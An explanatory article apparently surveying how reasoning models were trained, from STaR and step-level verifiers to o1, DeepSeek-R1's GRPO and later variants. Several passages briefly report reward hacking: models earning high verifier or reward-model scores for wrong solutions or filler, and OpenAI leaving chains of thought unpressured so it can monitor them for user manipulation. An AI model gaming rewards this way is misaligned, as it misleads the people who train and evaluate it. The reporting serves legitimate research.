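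The same loop helped a stronger model much more. In November 2022, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues published *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, in which they ran the loop for five rounds on a 70-billion-parameter DeepMind model, without the hints and with 96 attempts per problem. The model's GSM8K score rose from 45.7% to 63.6% with one answer per problem, and reached 76.5% when a vote among 96 answers decided the result.

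### Judging answers or judging steps

Uesato and colleagues mainly compared two kinds of supervision for training a model. Outcome supervision uses only the final answer, as STaR does. Process supervision covers every step, either by training the model to imitate human solutions or by having people mark the model's own steps.

For the second kind of data, people read solutions written by the model and marked the first major mistake. Every step before the mistake counted as correct, and every step from the mistake onward counted as incorrect. This produced 9,856 labels on 1,560 solutions. The researchers trained one verifier on these step labels and another on final answers alone. They measured how often each system gave a wrong answer and how often a solution with the right answer contained a faulty step.

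| Training of the solver | Choice among 96 solutions | Wrong answers | Faulty steps behind right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| STaR's loop | Vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitating human solutions | Vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| STaR's loop | Outcome verifier | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitating human solutions | Outcome verifier | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitating human solutions | Process verifier | 14.1% | 3.5% |

The two kinds of supervision gave similar answers but not equally sound reasoning. In one problem, a man uses 6 face masks a day, and the model had to work out how many he uses every 2 days. The model trained with STaR's loop wrote that "there are 2 days in a day" and multiplied 6 by 2 to get the correct answer, 12. The figures for faulty steps are rough because the people checking the steps often disagreed. The 19.8% figure would be 7.9% if two people had to find a mistake and 31.7% if one was enough.

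*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., May 2023) reached a different conclusion about final answers. The OpenAI team used the base version of GPT-4 and the harder MATH problems, and had people label about 800,000 steps across 75,000 solutions. To make each label more informative, they mostly showed people solutions that the current verifier rated highly but that ended in a wrong answer. They kept the generator fixed, so the experiment tested only how well a verifier picks from the generator's solutions.

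The process verifier estimated the probability that each step was correct, then multiplied these probabilities to score the solution. Ten steps at 0.98 each, for example, give a score of 0.82, but if one of them drops to 0.3, the score falls to 0.25. With this verifier, the system solved 78.2% of the 500 test problems. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, it got 72.9% right with the process verifier, 63.8% with the outcome verifier and 61.3% with a simple vote.

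This comparison did not isolate the effect of the type of supervision, because the outcome verifier had trained on different solutions, and about ten times as many. Lightman and colleagues therefore had the large process verifier label solutions for much smaller models, which gave them enough labels to train both kinds of small verifier on identical solutions. Process supervision produced better verifiers at every amount of data tested.

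They attributed the disagreement with Uesato and colleagues mainly to the number of step labels, of which they had about 80 times as many. In their own small-scale experiments, a little process supervision did about as well as a lot of outcome supervision, but process supervision did better when both methods used the same large set of solutions.

The difficulty of the problems probably mattered too. Wang, Li and colleagues (*Math-Shepherd*, 2023) tested both kinds of verifier on GSM8K and MATH. With solutions from a 70-billion-parameter model, the process verifier was ahead by 1.4 points on GSM8K and 4.1 on MATH. They suggested that the gap was smaller on GSM8K because its solutions have fewer steps, which leaves less to gain from locating the mistake. Scores on GSM8K were also above 90%, so there was little room for a difference.

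Another reason is that the outcome verifier of Uesato and colleagues had largely learned to judge steps, even though it was trained on outcomes. Its ratings matched the human step labels 85% of the time but its own training labels only 77% of the time, apparently because recognising a bad step in easy arithmetic is simpler than predicting the answer. The two papers are therefore compatible. Both found that step labels help a verifier recognise sound reasoning, and on harder problems with many more labels, this also produced more correct answers.

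### Replacing human labels

Having people label each step of a solution is expensive, and the labels did not transfer well from one model to another. OpenAI released its 800,000 labels, but they rated steps in GPT-4's solutions. Researchers at Google DeepMind later found that a PaLM 2 model could easily get high scores for wrong solutions from a verifier trained on those labels.

Wang, Li and colleagues, some of them at DeepSeek, produced step labels automatically. From each step of a solution, a model wrote eight different endings, and a program checked their final answers. If at least one was right, the step counted as good. In a test on 160 steps from GSM8K, a stronger model wrote four endings per step, and the resulting labels agreed with human judgement 86% of the time. More endings lowered the agreement, because the model sometimes reached the right answer despite a bad step.

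The researchers then used the verifier to provide rewards for reinforcement learning. They trained Mistral-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model already fine-tuned on mathematics. Its GSM8K score rose from 77.9% to 79.0% with one round of filtering and retraining, to 81.8% with rewards from an outcome verifier, and to 84.1% with a reward after every step. Rewarding every step also raised its MATH score from 28.6% to 33.0%.

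Automatic labels have since become common. *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* (2025) used the reasoning model QwQ-32B to label about 563,000 examples. The human labels are still used, for instance in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026).

Others dropped the verifier and returned to checking answers. In *Beyond Human Data* (December 2023), Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues applied a loop like STaR's, which they called ReST-EM, to Google's PaLM 2 models. The model attempted each MATH problem 32 times, and the researchers retrained the base model on up to ten correct solutions per problem. They left out STaR's hints, which in early tests had produced many more solutions with right answers but wrong reasoning. Unlike GPT-J, the PaLM 2 models benefited from varied sampling, possibly because stronger models less often reach a right answer by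 accident.

The largest PaLM 2 model scored 41.9% on MATH after three rounds, a gain of about six points. A single round with three times as many solutions gave 40.3%, so repeating the loop helped more than collecting extra data at the start. But on programming, which had only 2,342 training problems, a second round lowered the test score while the training score kept rising. Training on the model's own solutions also improved it more than training on human ones, even with just one solution per problem.

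All of these methods need problems with known answers. Zelikman, Harik and colleagues (2024), in *Quiet-STaR*, removed that requirement by training on ordinary web text. After every token, the model writes several short hidden "thoughts" and predicts the words that follow. A thought earns a reward if it makes the real continuation more probable than the other thoughts from the same point do on average:

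reward = log P(real continuation | this thought) − log (average P across thoughts).

Without training on either test, Mistral-7B improved from 5.9% to 10.9% on GSM8K and from 36.3% to 47.2% on CommonsenseQA, and longer thoughts helped more. These scores are for answers without a visible chain, so they are not comparable with the 84.1% above. They show that a model can learn something about reasoning without being given correct answers, but the gain was modest for a method that generates thoughts at every token. *Fast Quiet-STaR* (2025) later used reinforcement learning to train such a model to work without generating the thoughts.

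### Extra computation or a larger model?

Work on voting and verifiers had shown that a model can do better by generating more text. In August 2024, a month before o1, Snell, Lee and colleagues measured when this is a better use of computation than training a larger model (*Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective*). They tested a smaller PaLM 2 model on the MATH benchmark.

In beam search, the model writes several possible first steps, a process verifier selects the best, and the model continues each of those in several ways. This repeats until the solutions are complete. In revision, the model writes one answer after another and can see its earlier attempts. Prompting alone does not make models good at revision, so the researchers fine-tuned a model on sequences of up to four wrong answers followed by a right one.

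The better method depended on how often the model could already solve the problem. On easy problems, repeated revision worked best, while more beam search lowered accuracy because it selected steps that the verifier wrongly rated highly, such as repetitive filler. On harder problems, beam search beat choosing among complete solutions, and revision worked best when the model also made several fresh starts. On the hardest fifth, no method helped much. Matching the method to the difficulty gave about the same accuracy as picking the best of many complete solutions, with as little as a quarter of the computation.

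The researchers then compared the small model with one about 14 times larger, giving both the same total computation for training and use. Training takes about three times as many operations per token as answering. If *M* is the ratio of the models' sizes and *R* is the number of tokens the model will write over its lifetime divided by the number it trained on, the small model can spend

*M* + 3(*M* − 1)/*R*

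times its usual computation on each answer. With *M* = 14, a lightly used model (*R* = 0.16) can spend about 258 times as much and a heavily used one (*R* = 22) only about 16 times. In heavy use, the larger model's training cost is spread over so many answers that avoiding it saves little on each one.

With light use, the small model did better on easy and medium problems. The larger model was usually better on the hardest problems and under heavy use. The comparison somewhat favours the small model, since the larger one answered only once and the researchers did not count the 2,048 attempts per problem that they used to measure difficulty. Still, it gave developers a reason to use more computation when answering, at least for problems that a model had some chance of solving. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) reports a more extreme case: a 1-billion-parameter model with search beat one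 with 405 billion on the 500 MATH problems.

### What was still missing by mid-2024

The methods differ in what judges the model's work and in whether the solver itself keeps learning:

| Method | Who or what judges | What is judged | Do the solver's weights change? | Largest solver trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cobbe and colleagues, 2021 | Verifier trained on answers | Whole solution | Once, on human solutions | 175 billion |
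| Zelikman and colleagues, STaR, 2022 | Program | Final answer | Yes, over many rounds | 6 billion |
| Uesato and colleagues, 2022 | Program or verifiers | Final answer or each step | Yes, over five rounds | 70 billion |
| Lightman and colleagues, 2023 | Verifier trained on human labels | Each step | Once, to fix the format | GPT-4 (size unpublished) |
| Wang, Li and colleagues, Math-Shepherd, 2023 | Verifier trained on automatic labels | Each step | Yes, by reinforcement learning | 7 billion |
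| Singh and colleagues, ReST-EM, 2023 | Program | Final answer or test results | Yes, over about three rounds | PaLM 2-L (size unpublished) |
| Zelikman and colleagues, Quiet-STaR, 2024 | The text that follows | Effect of a thought on prediction | Yes, by reinforcement learning | 7 billion |
| Snell and colleagues, 2024 | Verifier trained on automatic labels | Each step or whole answer | Once, for revision | PaLM 2-S* (size unpublished) |

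None of these models learned to write long chains. Cobbe and colleagues capped solutions at 400 tokens, and Wang, Li and colleagues trained with a limit of 512, while *AceReason-Nemotron* later set a minimum of 2,000 tokens for DeepSeek-R1's solutions. Human step labels also discouraged the checking and backtracking common in R1's chains. Uesato and colleagues counted every step after a major mistake as incorrect, even one that repaired it. Lightman and colleagues multiplied the scores of the steps, so one bad step lowered the score of the whole solution. Snell and colleagues trained a model to correct itself, but they assembled its training examples from separate attempts, and about 38% of its correct answers became wrong at the next revision.

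Sustained on-policy training was also missing. Training is on-policy when the model learns from attempts by its current version. Singh and colleagues explained that this requires constant sampling and updating, which takes a great deal of computation with tens or hundreds of billions of parameters. They instead collected a large batch of attempts, trained on it and started again, stopping after a few rounds. Wang, Li and colleagues did use on-policy training, but their solver improved beyond what its verifier could reliably judge. After training, the solver's most common answer was often better than the one the verifier chose, and they left further rounds to future work. Snell and colleagues wanted their revision model to learn from its own successive attempts, but this required more computation than they had available.

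The remaining gap was scale, in both model size and amount of training. According to Singh and colleagues, earlier work on self-generated data had mostly used models with up to 7 billion parameters. DeepSeek's first GRPO experiments, in early 2024, also used a 7-billion-parameter model. The groups that trained larger models ran only a few rounds of training. Lightman and colleagues had GPT-4, thousands of checkable problems and a good verifier, but they deliberately left training the generator with reinforcement learning out of their study, calling it "a natural next step".

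## How were o1 and DeepSeek-R1 trained?

For o1, OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train the model that writes the solutions, a step Lightman and colleagues had left for later. The company announced the results on 12 September 2024 but published little about the method. DeepSeek's January 2025 paper and the longer version published in Nature that September describe the same general kind of training in enough detail for others to copy it. Most public knowledge of how to train a reasoning model therefore comes from DeepSeek.

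### What OpenAI disclosed

When OpenAI announced o1, it attributed the model's ability to a large-scale reinforcement learning algorithm that trains the model to use its chain of thought productively. The announcement did not specify the algorithm, the model's size, the training problems or how OpenAI calculated rewards. It included two charts of o1's accuracy on the AIME, a 15-question qualifying exam for the USA Mathematical Olympiad. Accuracy rises with the computation used for reinforcement learning in one chart and with the computation used for answering in the other.

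Both charts show computation on a logarithmic scale, where every doubling takes up the same width. A steady rise therefore means each doubling adds roughly the same number of points. If a doubling added 5 points, for instance, going from 40% to 60% would take 16 times the computation.

The announcement's table and text give these results for the 2024 AIME:

| Model | One answer | Majority of 64 answers | Best-rated of 1,000 answers |
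|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.3% | 13.4% | Not reported |
| o1-preview | 44.6% | 56.7% | Not reported |
| o1 | 74.4% | 83.3% | 93% |

The text also gives GPT-4o's score as 12%, or 1.8 questions out of 15, which matches neither figure in the table. The difference is small next to o1's 11.1 questions. More importantly, customers got only o1-preview in September, so they could not yet use the model that scored the well-known 74%. For the 93% result, o1 wrote 1,000 solutions to each problem and a learned scoring function ranked them, much like the verifier that Cobbe and colleagues had trained three years earlier.

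On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, GPT-4o scored 50.6% with a single answer per question and o1 scored 77.3%, higher than the experts with doctorates whom OpenAI recruited for comparison. MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, left less room for improvement, and the score rose from 88.0% to 90.8%. People comparing anonymous responses preferred o1-preview to GPT-4o by a wide margin for mathematics, coding and data analysis, but not for some language tasks.

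OpenAI also said that it did not train the chain of thought to comply with its policies or to please users, because it wanted to be able to monitor the chain, for example for signs that the model was manipulating a user. For the same reason, it kept the unedited text hidden.

### Did o1 search for its answers?

Outsiders had to guess at the rest, and one common guess was that o1 used an explicit search, in which a separate program decides which partial solutions to extend, as in the beam search that Snell and colleagues had tested. AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, had examined possible moves in this way. Sequoia Capital's *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI’s o1 Research Team* described o1 as the most general combination so far of language models with AlphaGo-style reinforcement learning. That description is consistent with explicit search but does not imply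 it.

*o1 a technical primer*, posted on the Alignment Forum, argued that o1 had no explicit search algorithm. In this account, the model writes one chain of thought and tries alternatives within it, and reinforcement learning makes it better at this. The primer called this the simplest possible way to add search to a language model, but acknowledged that nobody outside OpenAI knew exactly how o1 worked.

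OpenAI settled part of the question in February 2025 with *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025), which compares three of its systems. The first is o1, which writes a long chain of thought and can also write and run code while doing so. The second, o1-ioi, is a version of o1 with further training on programming for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a contest for school students. Engineers surrounded this version with a hand-designed selection procedure:

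1. The model wrote 10,000 programs for each part of a problem.
2. It also wrote generators for 256 test inputs, and the system grouped together programs that gave the same outputs on all of them.
3. The system ranked the groups, using a learned scoring function and the results of tests, and submitted up to 50 programs per problem.

This scored 213 points out of 600, around the middle of the field. Submitting 50 randomly chosen programs would have scored about 156, so the selection procedure added nearly 60 points.

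The third system, o3, was trained with much more reinforcement learning and used no such procedure. In a later test on the same six problems, it scored about 396 points, above the gold-medal threshold of roughly 360. OpenAI still had o3 make 1,024 attempts at each problem and submitted the 50 that had used the most computation, so some selection still happened outside the model. But o3's chain of thought now included part of what the engineers had built for o1-ioi. For some problems, o3 wrote a slow, simple program that was easy to get right, then checked its faster solution's outputs against it. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* reports that such strategies emerged from reinforcement learning without anyone specifying them.

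These disclosures support the primer's account of how the models answer questions. They don't show how OpenAI computed rewards or whether verifiers or search helped produce o1's training data. DeepSeek's work couldn't settle the second question either, but it showed that a developer could get similar results without verifiers or search.

### Comparing attempts at the same question

DeepSeek trained R1 with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), an algorithm its researchers had introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), eleven months before R1. GRPO simplifies proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the usual algorithm for training chatbots on human ratings.

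Both algorithms need a baseline, because a reward alone does not show whether an attempt was better than expected. A correct answer to a hard question should be reinforced more strongly than a correct answer to an easy one. PPO gets its baseline from a value model, a second network that predicts the final reward from each point in the text. The value model is usually about as large as the model being trained, so it uses a lot of memory. Its predictions also become less reliable in long chains of thought, where the model being trained may later discard what it wrote at the start.

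GRPO does without the value model. For each question, the model writes a group of *G* attempts, and the average reward of the group serves as the baseline. If *r*ᵢ is the reward of attempt *i*, its advantage is

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

Suppose the model answers a question eight times and gets it right twice, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25, and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. Each right answer therefore has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ 1.73, and each wrong answer has an advantage of (0 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ −0.58. Training then makes the tokens in the two right answers more probable and those in the six wrong answers less probable.

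A correct answer counts for more when fewer answers are correct. If only one of the eight had been right, its advantage would have been 2.65. If six had been right, each would have had an advantage of 0.58, and each of the two wrong answers would have had −1.73.

The formula also shows why a group that is all right or all wrong teaches the model nothing. Every reward then equals the mean, so every numerator, and with it every advantage, is 0. (The standard deviation is 0 too, and programs add a tiny constant to it to avoid dividing by zero.)

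The advantages then enter a formula that training tries to make as large as possible:

*J* = average over questions of { (1/*G*) Σ min[*ρ*ᵢ*A*ᵢ, clip(*ρ*ᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) *A*ᵢ] − β*D* }.

Here *ρ*ᵢ is the probability of attempt *i* under the current weights divided by its probability under the weights that produced it. It starts at 1 and rises as training makes the attempt more probable. The clip function keeps the ratio between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, which limits how far a single batch of attempts can move the model. With ε = 0.2, a correct answer from the example contributes 1.73 at first and at most 1.2 × 1.73 ≈ 2.08, so raising its probability by more than 20% adds nothing further.

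The last term discourages the model from drifting from a reference model, usually an earlier copy of itself. For each attempt, *s* is its probability under the reference model divided by its probability under the current one. *D* is the average of *s* − log *s* − 1 over the attempts, which is 0 when the two models give every attempt the same probability. If the current model makes an attempt half as probable as the reference model does, *s* is 2 and the value for that attempt is about 0.31. The constant β sets the weight of this term.

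### An algorithm that was not enough by itself

In *DeepSeekMath*, GRPO raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH and from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K. These were good results for an open model of that size, but nobody would have called it a reasoning model in the later sense. DeepSeek changed almost everything around the algorithm before it trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the early version of R1 that learned only from automatic rewards:

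| | DeepSeekMath, February 2024 | R1-Zero, January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on worked solutions | 671-billion-parameter base model |
| Source of rewards | A trained reward model | Programs with fixed rules |
| Attempts per question | 64 | 16 |
| Longest attempt | 1,024 tokens | 32,768 tokens, later 65,536 |
| Weight on staying near the reference model (β) | 0.04 | 0.001 |

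GRPO was probably not essential either. The supplement to the Nature version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), compares it with PPO on MATH, using a model with 16 billion parameters. PPO did considerably worse with a common default setting, but nearly matched GRPO after the researchers tuned one parameter. GRPO's advantage was that it needed less tuning and no second large network, which matters a great deal when the first has 671 billion parameters.

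DeepSeek-V3 also needs less computation than its size suggests, because it sends each token through a small selection of specialised subnetworks, called experts, and so uses only 37 billion of its parameters at a time. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* calculates that about 653 billion of the parameters belong to these experts. Using so few parameters per token saves a lot of computation during reinforcement learning, when the model has to write millions of long attempts.

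### R1-Zero: rewards without worked solutions

DeepSeek started R1-Zero from DeepSeek-V3-Base and skipped fine-tuning on worked solutions. Its researchers suspected that human solutions would limit the model, because such solutions often leave out the checking and rethinking that lead to an answer. They used a short template to instruct the model to put its reasoning between one pair of tags and its answer between another. They gave equal weight to the rewards for a correct answer and for following this format.

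The questions came from four areas. DeepSeek lists 26,000 mathematics problems, 17,000 programming problems along with 8,000 bugs to fix, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic problems. It left out mathematical proofs because a program could not easily mark them. It also avoided trained reward models for these subjects because it had found that such models were prone to reward hacking in long training runs.

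In each round, the model wrote 16 attempts at each of 512 questions, 8,192 in total. DeepSeek split these into 16 batches and updated the weights once on each batch. It then discarded the attempts and had the updated model write new ones. The full run had 10,400 updates, or 650 rounds and about 5.3 million attempts. Earlier groups had found such sustained on-policy training too expensive.

*DeepSeek-R1* reports that the run made 1.6 passes through the training questions. That would require a training set of about 208,000 questions, more than twice as many as DeepSeek lists.

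R1-Zero's AIME score for a single answer rose from 15.6% at the start of training to 77.9%, and a majority vote brought it to 86.7%. Many accounts, including ARC Prize's, give 71%, the figure from the original release in January 2025. In the run described in the later version, the researchers doubled the length limit after 8,200 updates, and the paper reports a clear jump in accuracy at that point. The extra training with longer attempts probably explains the higher score.

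The starting point also causes confusion. ARC Prize gives about 40% for "base DeepSeek V3", but DeepSeek's tables show 39.2% for the finished chat model. The base model from which R1-Zero started scored 15.6%, so by the later figures, reinforcement learning added about 62 points.

Most of R1-Zero's improvement was on hard problems. On the three easiest of MATH's five difficulty levels, its accuracy reached 90% to 95% early in training and stayed there. On the hardest level, its accuracy rose from about 55% to 90%.

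The attempts also grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, although the reward did not depend on length. DeepSeek's researchers chose ten words that suggest reflection, such as "wait", "mistake" and "check", and found that the model used them five to seven times as often by the end of training. "Wait" was almost absent at first, appeared occasionally between updates 4,000 and 7,000, and became frequent after 8,000. Other researchers later disputed whether training had created this self-correction or only made an existing behavior more common.

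*DeepSeek-R1* attributes the growth in response length solely to the model's own adaptation. That claim is too strong for the jump at update 8,200, since the researchers had just raised the length limit. The steady growth before then is better evidence of adaptation, because the limit stayed the same.

The phrase "without worked solutions" also applies only to the reinforcement learning. The base model's training data already included a great deal of mathematics and code, including web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek states that it did not add such answers on purpose but acknowledges that the base model may have learned from them indirectly. In *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (Gibney, 2025), Lewis Tunstall of the AI company Hugging Face judges the evidence "fairly clear" that reinforcement learning alone can give very high performance. R1-Zero's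 training is consistent with this if "alone" allows for pre-training that included plenty of reasoning.

### The four stages of R1

R1-Zero was good at mathematics, but its chains of thought were hard to read and switched between English and Chinese, and its training had not covered tasks such as writing. DeepSeek therefore built R1 in four stages, using R1-Zero mainly as a source of examples.

1. **Cold start.** R1-Zero wrote several attempts at thousands of questions, and DeepSeek kept readable ones with correct answers. People rewrote some in a conversational style, a language model rewrote the rest to match, and people checked the results. DeepSeek then fine-tuned the base model on these examples.
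2. **Reinforcement learning on reasoning.** This repeated R1-Zero's training with an extra reward, equal to the share of words in the chain that were in the intended language. The extra reward kept the language consistent at a small cost in coding performance.
3. **Fine-tuning on selected outputs.** The model from the second stage wrote new solutions, and DeepSeek kept about 600,000 correct ones. It added about 200,000 examples of writing, factual questions and other tasks, and fine-tuned the base model on the whole set.
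4. **Reinforcement learning on everything.** Programs still marked the reasoning tasks, while two trained reward models scored other responses for helpfulness and safety.

Accounts of the third stage differ. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, later updated to cover R1) states that DeepSeek fine-tuned the model from the second stage. DeepSeek's own papers state that it went back to the base model. If so, the second stage contributed to the final model only through the solutions it produced. STaR similarly retrains the original model in every round.

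The fourth stage lasted 1,700 updates, and DeepSeek used the reward models for helpfulness and safety only in the last 400. It limited their use because, in an earlier experiment with longer training on such rewards, the score from the helpfulness model kept rising while the model being trained got worse at Codeforces programming problems.

DeepSeek tested the model after each stage:

| | R1-Zero | After stage 1 and a first round of tests | After stage 2 | After stage 3 | Final R1 |
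|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9% | 59.0% | 74.0% | 78.1% | 79.8% |
| Codeforces rating | 1,444 | 1,534 | 1,687 | 1,746 | 2,029 |
| GPQA Diamond | 75.8% | 66.1% | 70.7% | 71.2% | 71.5% |
| Following instructions (IF-Eval) | 46.6% | 71.7% | 72.0% | 78.1% | 83.3% |
| Preferred responses (AlpacaEval 2.0) | 24.7% | 50.1% | 55.8% | 62.1% | 87.6% |

The cold start lowered the model's AIME score by almost 19 points, and the second stage reversed most of that drop. R1 still scored lower than R1-Zero on the science questions and on a Chinese mathematics olympiad, where it got 78.8% to R1-Zero's 88.1%. The later stages mainly made the model more useful for ordinary requests and better at programming.

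They also set the style of R1's chains of thought. R1-Zero tended to write "we" or avoid pronouns, while R1 often writes "I". DeepSeek chose this style because users find it more engaging, but warned that it can lead them to trust the model too much. The human-sounding tone is therefore partly a product decision and is poor evidence of how the model works.

On the standard tests, R1 came close to the December 2024 version of o1. It scored 79.8% on AIME against 79.2%, and its Codeforces rating was 2,029 against 2,061. (OpenAI's launch figure of 74.4% belongs to an earlier version of o1.)

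### Copying the result into small models

DeepSeek also used the 800,000 examples from the third stage to fine-tune six open models from the Qwen and Llama families, with 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters. It did not use reinforcement learning on these models. Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation.

The smallest of them solved 28.9% of the AIME problems, about three times GPT-4o's score. The 7-billion-parameter model solved 55.5%, and the 32-billion-parameter model solved 72.6%.

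DeepSeek also trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen base model with R1-Zero's method for more than 10,000 updates, to test whether a small model could do as well without distillation. It reached 47.0%, well below the distilled model of the same size. The result suggests that reinforcement learning works much better on a strong model, whose chains of thought can then be used to train smaller models cheaply. It also means that a developer with a good set of another model's chains can skip the most expensive step.

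### What did the training cost?

DeepSeek did not publish a price for R1 in January 2025. The Nature version gave the first one, as CTV News reported:

| Part of the work | Hours on one H800 chip | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating data for fine-tuning | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 147,000 | $294,000 |

Training R1-Zero took about 198 hours, or a little over eight days, on 512 Nvidia H800 chips. Training R1 took about another 80 hours on the same chips.

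The $294,000 covers only the step from the base model to R1. Gibney puts the cost of the base model at about $6 million, so the reasoning training added roughly 5%. Neither amount includes salaries, the purchase of the chips or unsuccessful experiments, and the table also leaves out DeepSeek's earlier trials of a 30-billion-parameter model on older chips. The $294,000 is based on an assumed rental rate for the chips, not on what DeepSeek paid. Even with generous allowances for all this, training a model to reason was cheap for anyone who already had a strong base model.

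### Two methods that DeepSeek gave up

DeepSeek also reported that process rewards, which score each step of a solution, had not worked. This failure carries some weight because Peiyi Wang, a core contributor to R1, was the first author of the Math-Shepherd paper on automatic step labels. Wang was also one of the two people credited with showing that rewards for final answers produce long chains of thought.

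DeepSeek gave three reasons against training with a model that judges each reasoning step. In general reasoning, it is hard to define what counts as a single step. It is also hard to judge whether a step is correct, since automatic labels may be unreliable and human ones are too expensive at that scale. Using a trained judge also encourages reward hacking, and retraining it takes more computation and complicates the process. DeepSeek still considered such judges useful for ranking finished answers or guiding a search.

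The second method was Monte Carlo tree search, which AlphaGo also used. The model divided its answer into parts, and a value model estimated which partial answers were worth extending. DeepSeek planned to train both models on the solutions the search found, then search again with the improved models.

Text has far more possible continuations than a board game has moves. DeepSeek limited how many the search could try at each point, but the search then often ended at a mediocre solution and missed better ones. The search also relied on a value model to guide every step, and DeepSeek could not train one that was accurate enough. Search did improve answers when paired with a value model trained in advance, but DeepSeek could not use it to improve the model repeatedly, the way AlphaGo had improved.

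DeepSeek cautioned that its failures do not prove these methods unworkable. But R1 came close to o1's results using one chain of thought and a reward at the end, so those results do not establish that o1 used a hidden search algorithm.

### Kimi k1.5

Another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, released Kimi k1.5 in the same week as R1. Its technical report, *KIMI K1.5* (2025), describes a model that, like R1, was trained by reinforcement learning to write long chains of thought, without tree search, a value model or process rewards. The model scored 77.5% on AIME. Because the two companies had worked independently, their results together are stronger evidence for this simple method than either result alone.

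Like GRPO, Kimi's algorithm compares each attempt's reward with the average reward of other attempts at the same question, though the details differ. Kimi k1.5's developers fine-tuned it on a small set of long worked solutions before reinforcement learning, so it had no counterpart to R1-Zero. Unlike R1, it can take images as well as text.

DeepSeek let its model's reasoning grow longer during training. Moonshot AI extended its limit to 128,000 tokens but later added a reward that favoured shorter correct attempts over longer ones, to stop the model from writing more than it needed. Moonshot also used the long-reasoning model to improve a version that answers briefly, which reached 60.8% on AIME.

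Moonshot AI explained its interest in reinforcement learning partly by the limited supply of text for pre-training.

### How the recipe has changed since

Most published recipes from 2025 and 2026 still start from GRPO, but few use it unchanged. Many of the changes come from DAPO, a variant that Yu and colleagues published in early 2025. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) gives DAPO's formula and uses it with four main differences from DeepSeek's GRPO.

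It drops every group in which all answers are right or all are wrong, so that each batch contains only questions the model can learn from. It also removes the penalty for moving away from the reference model, to let the model explore more freely. *AgentMath* (2025) and *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) leave the penalty out too. Removing it was a small change, because DeepSeek had already made the penalty weak and replaced the reference model every 400 updates.

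The third difference is a higher upper limit on how much a token's probability can rise in one batch. With ε = 0.2, a token's probability can rise from 0.5 to 0.6, but a rare token's can only rise from 0.01 to 0.012. A rare token that starts a useful new approach would therefore become more likely very slowly. Raising only the upper limit speeds this up without letting the probabilities of other tokens fall too quickly.

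The fourth concerns length. The original formula in *DeepSeekMath* averages over the tokens of each attempt before averaging over attempts. It therefore penalizes each token of a wrong answer with an advantage of −0.58 one-tenth as much if the answer has 5,000 tokens as if it has 500. Zichen Liu and colleagues argued in 2025 that this bias makes wrong answers grow longer, so part of the growth in length observed in such training may not reflect better reasoning. DAPO weights every token in the group equally.

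Liu and colleagues' variant, Dr. GRPO, also stops dividing by the standard deviation, because doing so gives extra weight to questions that the model almost always or almost never solves. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) relates the three methods by how they treat that standard deviation: GRPO divides by it, Dr. GRPO does not, and DAPO discards the groups where it is zero.

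Rewards and tasks have also changed. *Reasoning Curriculum* omits format rewards because they can hinder exploration. *RLVE* (2025) replaces a fixed list of problems with environments that adapt to the model, which should keep more questions at a useful difficulty.

More significantly, models now learn to act while they reason. R1 could not use a search engine or a calculator, and DeepSeek had done little reinforcement learning on software engineering because each attempt took too long to check. *AgentMath* and *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* apply GRPO to models that call tools in the middle of a solution. *KIMI K2* describes how Moonshot AI generated large numbers of practice tasks for agents and trained its later model, Kimi K2, in both real and simulated environments. Models are still rewarded after the attempt, but the attempt can now include running a program and reading the result.

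Branching has also returned in a different role since DeepSeek's failure with Monte Carlo tree search. *Difficulty-Adaptive Tree-Structured Policy Optimization for Expanding Reasoning Coverage in RLVR* (2026) arranges a model's training attempts as a tree to widen the range of problems the model can solve.

GRPO remains the standard baseline for new methods. In October 2026, *Improving Reasoning with Rollout Agreement for Group-Based Policy Optimization* (2026) reported a gain of 6.0 points over GRPO on five mathematics tests (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.6), with almost the same training time. The gain shrank to 2.1 points when models had four attempts at each problem. These experiments used models of about 1.5 billion parameters, and a training run took just over 11 hours. The companies with the strongest models publish far less about their training, so it is unclear how closely those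 models still follow the methods described in the open literature.

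## How much did reasoning training add, and what did it add?

Reinforcement learning raised the AIME score of DeepSeek's base model from 15.6% to 77.9%, but a gain on one test is hard to compare with other advances in AI. Some researchers have therefore estimated how much extra computation would have produced the same improvement. Others have asked whether the training gave models new abilities or made existing ones easier to elicit.

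### A tenfold saving in computation

In a 2025 article for Epoch AI, Anson Ho and Arden Berg asked how much more pre-training GPT-4o would have needed to match o1. They call this multiple the compute-equivalent gain, and they estimated it in three steps:

1. They collected test scores for models from the same family, with estimates of the computation used to pre-train each one, and fitted an S-shaped curve to the results.
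2. They found the point on the curve that matches the reasoning model's score and read off the computation there.
3. They divided that amount by the computation used to train the reasoning model's ordinary counterpart.

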